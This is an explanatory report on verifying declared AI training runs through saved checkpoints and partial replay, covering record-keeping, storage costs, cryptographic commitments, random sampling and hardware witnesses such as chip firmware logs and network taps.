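# Checking declared AI training runs with saved weight checkpoints and partial replay

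## What a declared training run is and how replay could check it

A declared training run is one whose AI developer has told an outside party how much computation it used, what data went in, how the model learned and which model it produced. Partial replay is a proposed way to test that description. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors later choose a few of those intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspectors could come from a domestic regulator, a rival state or an international body. No agreement between states relies on this method yet, but several proposed agreements include it.

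Replay can only test declared runs. Inspectors have nothing to replay for a secret run, so they need other ways to find one, such as tracking chips from the factory or searching for hidden data centers.

### Weights, steps and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic which training adjusts are the weights, and together they are the model: whoever copies them has copied it. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of training examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and works out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss. The result is the gradient. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one step as

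W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇L(i−1)

Here W(i) is the weights after step i, ∇L(i−1) is the gradient of the average loss over the batch at the previous weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. A large run repeats this update thousands or millions of times.

Most large models are trained with a refinement of that rule. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each new step. These averages are the optimizer state, and without them nobody can repeat a step faithfully, even with the right weights and batch. So a checkpoint here means a saved copy of the weights at one moment, together with the optimizer state and anything else the program needs to resume from there.

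Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, would need about 3,600 days to do that much arithmetic at its nominal speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

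The last term, hash function, comes from cryptography and means a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with that hash. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash today and the file next year, and the inspector can tell whether it is the file the developer had when they handed over the hash.

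### What a developer might declare, and why its word is not enough

Shavit lists properties of a run that an inspector could establish from its records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, match similar properties to rules that states might want. The main ones look like this:

| What the developer declares | Where it shows in the record | A rule it could serve |
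|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the model, amount of data, number of steps | A ceiling in FLOP, or a duty to report larger runs |
| Kind of data | The training data, in order | No code for exploiting security holes |
| Training method | Code and settings | A limit on the share of steps that use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) |
| Resulting model | The final checkpoint | A score on a capability test that the model may not exceed |

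Rules can also combine these. An agreement might say that a model trained to write code by reinforcement learning with more than a certain amount of compute must score below a certain limit. Baker and colleagues observe that most of the work is the same whatever the rule, since inspectors have to establish which code, data and weights the developer actually used, and can then run the tests the agreement calls for. Replay is part of establishing what the developer used.

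Checking a training run costs much more than believing the developer, but a permitted run and a forbidden one look alike from outside the data center because, as Shavit points out, they need the same hardware and may differ only in code and data. Testing the product that the developer sells is a partial remedy at best, since it misses models that the developer keeps to itself and reveals little about how a model came to behave as it does. Inspectors can't settle the matter by examining the finished weights either. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, judged current techniques for understanding the inside of these models inadequate for reliable verification between parties, and held that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

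Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraining only themselves could leave them strategically worse off. The same worry gives each party a reason to misstate what it trained. Full openness would remove this risk, but hardly anyone would accept it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares the problem to arms control because states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses they learn of, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. A usable check therefore has to convince a rival that a declaration is accurate without giving that rival the model.

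### The check from start to finish

Shavit gives several reasons why training the whole model again and comparing the results would fail as a check. It would take as much compute as the original run, the developer would have to reveal its data and weights, and small differences in how hardware does arithmetic make even two repetitions of the same run drift apart. The problem is worse if the repeat starts from different random weights, because two honest runs then end at different, equally valid models.

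Short stretches of training are easier to reproduce than long ones. When a few steps are rerun from a fixed checkpoint with fixed batches, the results match except for tiny rounding differences. Partial replay depends on this, and *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking training in scientific work, builds on it.

Suppose a training run takes 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 100 segments.

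1. Record. The developer keeps a training record: the code and settings, the random seeds (the numbers from which the program generates its "random" choices), the data in the order in which the model saw it, and the checkpoints.
2. Commit. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the record before either side knows which segments will come up. Any later change to a file would show.
3. Sample. The inspector draws some segments at random, say five.
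4. Replay. For each of them the developer produces the starting checkpoint and the batches. The inspector compares these with the hashes, loads them and runs the 1,000 steps again. Five segments cost about 5 percent of the original compute.
5. Compare. The replayed weights will not equal the declared ones exactly, so the inspector measures the distance between them and asks whether harmless hardware differences could account for it.
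6. Report. The inspector reports whether the record held up. If it did, the inspector can use it to test whether the run kept to the rule, for instance by adding up the compute or searching the data.

Shavit proposes running the replay on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. Only the result would leave the cluster.

Nguyen and colleagues built a small working version of the procedure. A scientist trains a model and, after each full pass through the data, posts a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A number generated only after the posting is then used to pick segments at random, and a second scientist replays those segments and records a verdict. They carried out 2,700 training runs this way, some honest and some not, and the replay took under 1.5 seconds per run.

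They also tried a method that takes less computation, which looks for oddities in a run's statistics, such as the size of the gradient at each step. This caught strong tampering with the gradients, but only re-execution could tell honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics; none of the statistical detectors they tried could. This is decent evidence for replaying a run rather than only reading its logs, but it comes from networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The second scientist also handles the weights openly, which a rival state could not expect to do.

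### A developer that cheats only if it expects to go unseen

Replaying only a sample of segments can miss false ones. If 10 of the 100 segments above are false, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about 42 percent of the time. Whether that chance of detection is high enough depends on the party being checked.

Shavit assumes what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a party cares about its chance of exposure, which checking a sample can raise substantially without making detection certain. A simple calculation shows how much deterrence depends on this assumption. Let B be the developer's gain from a successful violation, L its loss if exposed, and p the probability of exposure. If exposure also wipes out the gain, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − p)B is greater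 than pL. At a 42 percent chance of exposure, a developer that stands to lose more than about 1.4 times what it could gain should stay honest.

However, a developer may well keep the gain, B, even after inspectors catch it. Shavit concedes that once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without anyone noticing. In that case the penalty deters only if pL exceeds B, which requires the loss, L, to be about 2.4 times the gain. A loss that large seems easy to impose on an ordinary company through fines and prosecution. It is much less clear that one could be imposed on a government that expects the model to bring lasting military superiority, a possibility that Harack raises for superintelligent systems. Inspectors checking a sample might still discover such a government's violation, but the prospect of discovery would not prevent it.

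A developer can also refuse to cooperate. Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as financial auditing does, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections allow a similar presumption. States have accepted intrusive inspections when they got something in return. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

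### From ownership disputes to agreements between states

The idea began with Jia and colleagues, who wanted a way to prove who had trained a model. After a theft, the thief and the owner hold identical weights, but only the owner produced the thousands of intermediate states that led to them. A saved sequence of those states, which a judge could check by re-running some of the steps, would serve as evidence. They called this proof-of-learning, after proof-of-work, the older technique that Bitcoin uses to show that computing effort has been spent. They also intended it for companies that outsource training to computers they do not control.

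The scheme assumed an outside attacker who had the final weights and the dataset but didn't know the random choices made during training. A false record counted as a success only if producing it took fewer resources than honest training.

Shavit considered the case where the developer itself may be lying about its training run. A developer that really trained the model can use the true record to make a false one, and a state hiding a forbidden run might be willing to pay twice the cost of training to do so. Shavit thought this was harder than the original problem and left a provably secure solution to later research. To tie the record to physical hardware, the proposal would have chips log hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer would have to produce a training record that accounts for each logged hash, and governments would keep track of who owns the chips.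 The proposal was modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

In later reports, replay is one tool among many. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, make it part of compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors re-run part of it, and the operator then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues place replay in one of six layers of verification, alongside power meters and other sensors. They also separate checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. They list how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial replay among the unsolved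 problems. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that three included re-running declared workloads.

Verification became part of a much more prominent debate that same month. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later 1,171, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The statement asks for the option to slow down later but doesn't call for a pause now, and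 it names no particular tool.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be placed inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He called this the key step for making commitments verifiable. He left open how to verify agreements with authoritarian governments, treating it as a challenge to take seriously. US state legislators also appealed to the companies for a pacing framework that third parties could independently verify (New York State Assembly, 2026).

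*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* has the closest link to replay. It lists, as an example of a claim to verify, that training follows agreed code and data. Its author, Amodo, is an engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer. Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but frontier developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to Baker and colleagues.

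## What the developer has to record and keep

To replay a stretch of training, an inspector has to put a computer into the same state as the developer's at the start of that stretch and then run the same steps. Shavit divides the record needed for this into three parts: the settings (M), the training data in order (D) and the checkpoints (W). Large runs change along the way, so many entries in the record apply to only some of the steps.

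### Settings, data and checkpoints

The settings include the design of the model, the loss function, the learning rate and the random seed. A wrong learning rate makes every replayed step too large or too small. The seed matters because random numbers determine the initial weights, the order of the data and, in some models, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. With the seed alone, an inspector can reproduce these only by starting from the beginning of the run. To start in the middle, the inspector also needs the state of the random number generator at that point, so each checkpoint has to include it.

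Shavit also uses the seed to check that the first checkpoint is untrained. An inspector can confirm this if the rules require developers to generate the initial weights from a short seed with a known program. Without this check, a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights, and keep every one under a compute ceiling.

The code and the software underneath it also change. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes a team at Argonne National Laboratory that merged outside changes into its training code 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these merges could have shifted the random numbers, so after each one the team runs 50 steps and checks that the loss, gradient size and peak memory use exactly match those of the earlier version. Foreman recommends keeping the version of everything fixed, including the tokenizer,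 which cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) that the model reads. An inspector needs those versions for every segment.

The developer should record the hardware layout because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A large run spreads its sums over thousands of chips, and the layout determines the order. If the inspector uses another layout, the replay still runs but ends with slightly different weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026), a proposal for proving facts about a run without revealing the model, therefore requires the developer to commit to the low-level routines, the order in which they combine sums and the number formats, among other things.

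Settings can change so much within one run that a single settings file would be wrong for most of it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 models, describes such a run. Meta trained the largest model on 8,192 chips and later on 16,384. It raised the batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million, and near the end it increased, in six stages, the length of text the model could read.

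Meta also changed the data during training, adding non-English text, mathematics and more recent web pages, and cutting back on material it later judged to be poor. An inspector who had the full dataset but not the order would put the wrong examples into each batch and get different gradients and different weights. The order takes little space to store. Nguyen and colleagues have the scientist record index numbers for the examples in each batch, which is enough as long as nobody alters the underlying files. Foreman warns that collecting the same web pages again breaks reproducibility. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so no list of examples exists in advance.

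The last part, the checkpoints, must hold the optimizer state as well as the weights. Even a complete set may not lead to the declared model. Meta's final pre-trained model was an average of several checkpoints from the end of the run. Meta then put it through six rounds of further training, where it also averaged models from different experiments. No segment of training produces these averages, so the record has to list which checkpoints went into each one. Recalculating an average takes little compute, but an inspector who doesn't know about this step would find that an honest record doesn't lead to the declared model.

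### How much storage a large run needs

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's account, is old by now but makes a good worked example because Meta published unusually full details. The model has 405 billion weights and is dense, so it uses all of them for every token. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, lists 15.6 trillion tokens of training data for it. Training a dense model takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta planned the learning rate over 1.2 million steps. It reached about 400 trillion operations a second on each H100 chip, and at that speed the run would take about 67 days on 16,384 chips.

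The weights take 810 GB at two bytes each. A full checkpoint takes 14 bytes per weight, or 5.7 TB, because training usually also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each weight, and Adam adds two running averages of four bytes each.

Published figures agree fairly well with this:

- *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives 980 GB for a model with 70 billion weights, which is exactly 14 bytes each.
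- The benchmarking group MLCommons uses 5.29 TB for a 405-billion-weight model in its storage tests, or 13 bytes. For a model with a trillion weights it uses 15 TB.
- Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes 12 bytes, or 4.86 TB. This leaves out the two-byte copy, which a program can recreate by rounding the four-byte one.
- Foreman measured 232 GB for a model with 20 billion weights, just under 12 bytes.
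- Vaske (2026), in *Enabling AI Storage Benchmark Evolution*, puts the optimizer state of a 405-billion-weight model at 2.4 to 4.8 TB.

A checkpoint size of 5.7 TB is at the high end, and a careful developer could reduce that by about 14 percent. The training data adds little to the total storage. At four bytes per token, all 15.6 trillion tokens take up about 62 TB, the same as 11 checkpoints.

Storage has become expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports a price of $22,600 for a 30 TB data-center solid-state drive (SSD), or about $750 per terabyte. At the ratio in the title, hard disks would cost about $40 per terabyte. TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* gives a ratio of 15, which would put hard disks nearer $50. The table uses the Tom's Hardware figures and covers only the drives, not spare copies, servers or power.

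| Checkpoints kept | Steps per segment | Storage | Hard disks | SSDs | Chip time to replay one segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 5.7 PB | $0.23 million | $4.3 million | 1,100 H100-days |
| 10,000 | 120 | 57 PB | $2.3 million | $43 million | 110 H100-days |
| 100,000 | 12 | 570 PB | $23 million | $430 million | 11 H100-days |

(A petabyte, PB, is 1,000 TB.)

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for a run of this size and use $100 million in their calculations. On that budget, storing 1,000 checkpoints on hard disks adds about 0.2 percent to the cost of the run. Storing 100,000 checkpoints adds 23 percent on hard disks, and on SSDs it would cost over four times as much as the training. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 percent overhead far more readily than a 20 percent one, and warns that very strict verification may make states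 less likely to comply.

These prices may not last. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that demand from AI data centers had doubled the price of both kinds of drive, and TrendForce put the rise in SSD contract prices at 20 to 25 percent for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Tom's Hardware also reports that hard disks are sold out through 2027, so a developer that suddenly had to keep a large record might have trouble buying the drives even if it had the money.

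Saving only 1,000 checkpoints would take less storage, but replaying one segment would then take 1,100 H100-days (see the last column of the table), so a small cluster could check very little. With shorter segments, the inspector can sample more of them in the same computing time. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe a system for auditing cloud companies that train models for clients, and note that smaller blocks give a better chance of detection at the same sampling rate. They also divide the model into groups of layers so that a secure processor with little memory can check one group at a time. This requires extra records of what passes between the groups. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for checking outsourced training, keeps only the two ends of each interval and acknowledges that this trades storage against security.

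Saving checkpoints also slows training. Meta's storage system could write 2 TB a second, so a 5.7 TB checkpoint takes nearly three seconds. If the chips wait each time, saving 1,000 checkpoints takes a negligible share of the run, while saving 100,000, or about one a minute, takes around 5 percent. Developers can shorten the wait by copying the checkpoint to memory and writing it to storage in the background. For Foreman's 20-billion-weight model, this cut the pause from 23.6 seconds to 5.4, although a careless first version interfered with communication between the chips and crashed the whole job.

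For a run like Llama's, saving about 10,000 checkpoints on hard disks seems a reasonable compromise. The drives would cost about 2 percent of the training budget, and pausing training to save the checkpoints would cost about half a percent.

### Which checkpoints to keep

The simplest rule is to keep every checkpoint until the inspection is over. The inspector can then select any segment of the run at any time, and the developer only has to fetch the files. Saving a checkpoint at each of the 1.2 million steps would take 6,800 PB, about 28 times the capacity of the 240 PB system that Meta used for the run. In practice, the developer would have to save checkpoints at a chosen interval and keep all of those.

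Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling window instead. The developer stores the weights after every step but deletes them once they are, for example, 100 steps old. At 810 GB a step this takes 81 TB, which costs about $61,000 even on SSDs. The cost is low because the window is short, covering about eight minutes of training in this example. The window suits an automatic system that challenges the developer during training, but an inspector who arrives a week later will find only the last eight minutes of the run. It also leaves out the optimizer state, so an inspector can use the saved weights to check the computation within a step but not to resume training. Including the optimizer state would raise the total to about 570 TB.

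Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see two options for sampling from the whole run. The developer can keep everything, or keep a few checkpoints and regenerate the states between them when an inspector asks, by training again from the nearest earlier checkpoint. The second option saves a great deal of space, but only works well if training is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result down to the last bit. If the developer hashed an intermediate state during the run and then deleted it, a regenerated version that differs in a single bit won't match the hash, and the inspector can't tell whether the cause is a rounding difference or a substituted file.

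Ordinary training on graphics chips isn't deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making it deterministic adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to training time, based on a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. This is harder for Llama 405B because Meta also split individual layers across chips. With layers split this way, the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The researchers propose new software to avoid this loss.

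Even without that difficulty, the saving is doubtful. On a $100 million run, determinism would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million. The same money would buy 40 to 200 PB of hard disks at $40 per terabyte, enough for roughly 7,000 to 36,000 checkpoints. A developer that wants determinism only to save space would probably do better to buy disks. A stronger reason to pay for determinism is that it would let the inspector demand an exact match when replaying a segment.

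Nguyen and colleagues use a fourth rule, which is to sample during the run and delete the checkpoints that aren't drawn. Their scientist does this after each pass through the data, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. They tested it only on very small models, but the savings look even greater for large ones. If the developer in the Llama example saved 100,000 checkpoints and the inspector drew a sample once a day, the developer would hold about 1,500 at a time, plus the segments already drawn. These would fit in 8.5 PB, or about $340,000 of hard disks instead of $23 million. But the developer would still have to write a checkpoint every minute, and the inspector could not later check a segment that wasn't drawn the first time.

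### What developers already save

Developers save checkpoints anyway, because large clusters often break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 405B. Faulty hardware caused most of the 419 unexpected ones, and the other 47 were for planned work such as updating firmware or changing the settings or dataset. A single failed chip can stop the whole job, which then has to restart from the last checkpoint.

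A checkpoint for this purpose already contains most of what replay needs. Foreman lists the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. For verification, developers would therefore mostly have to keep files they already know how to make.

Recovering from a crash requires only the latest good checkpoint, so a developer worried only about crashes has no reason to keep them all. Epoch AI calculates that the best interval for Llama 405B would have been one checkpoint every four minutes. Over 54 days, that would have produced about 19,000 checkpoints totaling 110 PB, nearly half the capacity of Meta's storage system. Meta said it saved checkpoints for recovery and debugging. Some checkpoints may never be written to disk. Epoch AI describes a faster method in which chips hold copies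 of one another's state in memory, and notes that Google DeepMind used something similar for its Gemini models.

Recovery also tolerates changes that replay does not. Foreman describes converting a checkpoint so that the run can resume on a different arrangement of chips, but the record then needs to show a different layout for the next segment. A restarted job can also pick up newer code. Since the developer only needs training to continue sensibly, it doesn't have to record these changes as carefully as an inspector would want.

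The developer should record restarts. After a crash, the chips repeat the steps since the last checkpoint, so some of their work never appears in the finished sequence. Epoch AI estimates that Meta lost about 2.1 percent of its training time to saving checkpoints and recovering from failures. In that time, the chips could have done about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, over twice the training compute of GPT-3. If inspectors accept crashes as an explanation for missing chip time, they need logs showing when each crash happened and how many steps had to be repeated.

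### How long to keep the record, and how to protect it

In Shavit's proposal, the developer keeps the record until the inspector has examined it. In its example calculations, the goal is to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. For the Llama example, the developer would then have to keep the earliest checkpoints for about 100 days (67 days of training plus another month). Developers would also have to keep records of small experiments, at least those run on chips that inspectors might pick, because without a matching record inspectors can't tell whether a hash logged by a chip came from a large run or a small one.

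There are good reasons to keep the record longer. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to an ambiguous result with a more intensive investigation, such as sampling more of the workload. They can't do that if the developer has deleted everything outside the first sample. Shavit expects inspectors to build private collections of tests for false records, and new tests can only be run on records that still exist. As a compromise, the developer could delete most checkpoints once a run has passed but keep the hashes, settings, data order and a few hundred checkpoints spread across the run. In the example, 300 checkpoints take up 1.7 PB and cost about $70,000 to store on hard disks.

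Keeping checkpoints also creates a risk of theft. Each one contains a complete model, and those from late in the run may be almost as good as the finished one. A thief could use the model without the optimizer state, and the weights alone take 810 GB, so a single 30 TB drive could hold 37 copies. With a full checkpoint and the data, the thief could also continue the training. The rest of the record would be valuable to a competitor even without the weights, because it describes exactly how to build the model.

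Keeping many checkpoints raises the risk of theft, because they sit on more drives, for longer, and more people need access to them. The risk doesn't grow in proportion to their number, since a thief needs only the last one. Moving them gives thieves another chance. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of partial replay in which the operator gives the entire training record to a data center that both sides trust. In the Llama example with 1,000 checkpoints, that would mean moving 5.7 PB. If the operator had to move only the segments that the inspector draws, five segments would include at most ten checkpoints, or 57 TB.

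Baker and colleagues consider how to store training data and users' prompts, which may include medical records or state secrets. They suggest keeping the data encrypted in a physically secure building in its owner's own country and deleting it quickly, perhaps within days, when the inspectors find no discrepancy. They also suggest letting the inspector choose a small sample from a list of hashes without seeing the data, so that the developer stores only that sample. All of these measures could apply to checkpoints. Encryption is the easiest, because the developer can hash each file before encrypting it and decrypt it only if the inspector selects it. Quick deletion would most limit what a thief could find, but it would also leave inspectors with the least to re-examine if doubts arose later.

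## Fixing the record in advance and drawing the sample

Saved checkpoints count as evidence only if the developer commits to the whole record, and can no longer change it, before learning which segments the inspector will replay. Otherwise the developer could wait for the draw and put all its effort into making those few segments look right.

### How a hash fixes a checkpoint

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, reduces a 5.7 TB checkpoint from the Llama example to 32 bytes. Changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different hash.

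To get around this, the developer would need two files with the same hash, one to train with and one to show. The fastest known method of finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) attempts. Even if each attempt took only one arithmetic operation, that would be about nine trillion times the compute of the Llama run. Honest hashing takes far less compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the hashing speed of one H100 chip at 80 to 120 GB a second, so a single chip could hash a full checkpoint in about a minute.

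Rounding differences during replay don't cause trouble here, because the inspector checks the hash of the declared checkpoint only, not of the replayed one.

A matching hash shows that the file existed when the developer handed over the hash and hasn't changed since, but not that the file came from real training. A developer can hash random numbers, or hash the same checkpoint many times. Nguyen and colleagues simulated a cheater that stopped training early and then committed its last genuine checkpoint for every step it had skipped. Hashes of those files would all have matched. Replay exposed the cheating because rerunning the steps changed the weights, while the declared weights stayed the same.

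A hash also gives only the latest date at which a file could have been made. A developer might finish a run in March and release the hashes one by one in June, as if it were training live. To prevent this, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the inspector pick random examples for the first batch after the developer has committed to its data and initial weights. All later weights depend on that batch, so the weights from the March run would not match those from a run that used it.

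### One value for a thousand checkpoints

With a Merkle tree, the developer can commit to all 1,000 checkpoints at once. It hashes each checkpoint, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500 values. Repeating the pairing gives 250, then 125, and after ten rounds a single value, the root. The developer hands over only this 32-byte root. Changing any checkpoint would change its hash, then the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root.

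To open checkpoint 412, the developer supplies the file and the ten hashes (320 bytes in total) needed to compute the root from it. The inspector hashes the file, joins the result to the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the other nine. The final value must equal the root. The order of left and right joins also gives the checkpoint's position, so the developer can't answer a request for number 412 with number 413. With 100,000 checkpoints, the developer would supply 17 hashes per opening.

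For checkpoints alone, a tree is a convenience, since a plain list of 1,000 hashes takes only 32 KB. It matters more for the training data. If the developer cuts 15.6 trillion tokens into pieces of 8,000, a list of hashes for the roughly two billion pieces would take 62 GB. With a tree, the developer still hands over only 32 bytes and can open any piece with 31 hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a tree in the same way inside a checkpoint, so that the developer can open the weights of one layer and leave the others closed.

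However, a hash hides a file only from people who can't guess its contents. Nobody can guess 405 billion trained weights, but the number of plausible learning rates and batch sizes is limited, so a rival could hash candidate settings files until one matched. A rival could more easily check whether the developer trained on a certain public textbook, by hashing the textbook and looking for the result among the neighboring hashes that come with each opening. The initial weights are also at risk if the developer generates them from a short seed with a known program. A 32-bit seed has only about four billion possible values, and someone who knew the model's design could try them all.

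The solution is a salt, a random string that the developer adds to a file before hashing it and keeps secret until it opens that file. With a 32-byte salt, a correct guess about the file no longer helps the rival, who would have to guess the salt too. The developer is just as bound as before, because changing the salt would also change the hash. Each file needs its own salt, because opening one file reveals its salt and would remove the protection from any other file that shared it.

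### The order of events

The developer commits to its settings and data before training starts. Shavit explains that this makes a false record harder to build, because the developer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce and so can't choose data and settings that would appear to lead to them. Jia and colleagues had a similar concern about private datasets. A developer that could keep its data secret and uncommitted until someone asked for it might then make up a dataset that fits a false record.

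Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine the hash of the training specification with the Merkle roots of the data and the initial weights into one public value. The developer can also add promises to it, such as a maximum number of FLOP, which inspectors check as the run proceeds.

Training plans change during real runs. Meta changed its batch size and data mix several times while training Llama 3. A developer could still make such changes if it committed to each one before the steps it affects. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle this way, as Shavit concedes, because much of its data doesn't exist in advance.

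During training, the developer commits to the checkpoints as it makes them. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, it posts one Merkle root after each epoch (a full pass through the data). Large language models are trained on most of their data only once, so a daily root would suit them better. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chain the values together by including the previous entry's hash in each new one, so that nobody can later insert, remove or reorder entries. At the end, the inspector signs the last value in the chain, so that nothing before it can be changed.

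Only then does the draw take place, and it has to come from randomness that the developer could not have foreseen. There are several ways to get it:

- Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a blockchain, which doesn't exist until after the commitment.
- The inspector can choose a secret random number before the run, give the developer its hash, and reveal the number once the record is frozen. The developer then knows that the inspector didn't tailor the draw to what it saw in the record.
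- Both sides can commit to a random number, reveal them together and add them up. The sum is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly.

Deriving the draw from the record's own root would be simpler, but dangerous if the developer can compute the root in private. The developer could change an unimportant byte, recompute the root and see which segments would be drawn, then repeat this until the draw was favorable. If a false record has a 5 percent chance of passing, finding a favorable draw would take about 20 tries on average.

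The check also needs a rule for files that the developer can't produce. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya treats a missing file as outright failure, whereas a replay that doesn't match leads to an investigation. The rule is strict because a dishonest developer could otherwise withhold incriminating files, blame a broken drive, and ask for another draw. Developers therefore need spare copies, since an honest developer that had lost 1 percent of its segments would fail a check of 299 segments about 95 percent of the time, just as a dishonest one would.

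### Who witnesses the commitments

In the simplest arrangement, the developer makes every commitment itself. Under the scheme of Jia and colleagues, the developer signs the record and has it timestamped or publishes it in a public ledger, so that nobody else can claim to have published it first. Companies could start doing this now, as Shavit recommends. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a developer could produce a consistent set of hashes for computations that never took place. It could also commit honestly to a permitted run and leave a forbidden one undeclared. An independent witness therefore has to connect the hashes to the machines.

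**Chip firmware.** Shavit proposes that chips keep a log of the weights they hold. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, which training updates at every step. At random moments, the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) would briefly freeze the chip, copy its piece of the weights to the developer's storage, and save a hash of that piece where only the firmware can write. The moments are random because a developer who knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot. Later, for each logged hash, the developer must present a training record that leads to weights containing that piece. A piece has millions or billions of values, so an unrelated run would never match by accident.

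In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. With 16,384 chips, as in the Llama example, one of them would take a snapshot about every 53 seconds, or 110,000 times over the run. If each snapshot paused the whole cluster for a second, training would slow by about 2 percent.

The firmware also has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies between programs. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to distinguish these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor. Many chips sold before such a scheme began would lack the necessary security features. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to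 look for signs of tampering.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, for example by splitting the light in an optical fiber. During training, servers exchange results at every step, so taps can pick up traces of the whole run. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an inspector's device hashes this traffic. When the inspector later challenges a step, the developer must rerun it and reproduce the same traffic. This works only if training and communication are deterministic. Other checks are much simpler, such as counting the exchanges. If the taps record more than the declared number of steps would produce, the developer trained for longer than it declared.

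Cankaya has worked out how to use taps when neither side trusts the other's electronics. The inspector's tap sends out only hashes, over a fiber that splits so that both sides receive the same signal. The developer recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap isn't leaking anything else. The developer also re-sends the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. A second split then lets the inspector confirm that the hashes got through unchanged.

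Taps have trouble keeping up with training traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want a device that can hash at least 50 GB a second, while Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card hashes about 10. There is also no stable public format that specifies which bytes on the cable belong to which part of the computation. Taps between servers also miss all traffic between chips in the same server. Cankaya's default is to tap only the links that connect a group of machines to the outside, which works well for a model answering users. For training, the group might have to be the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to handle the fast internal links, probably by sampling them.

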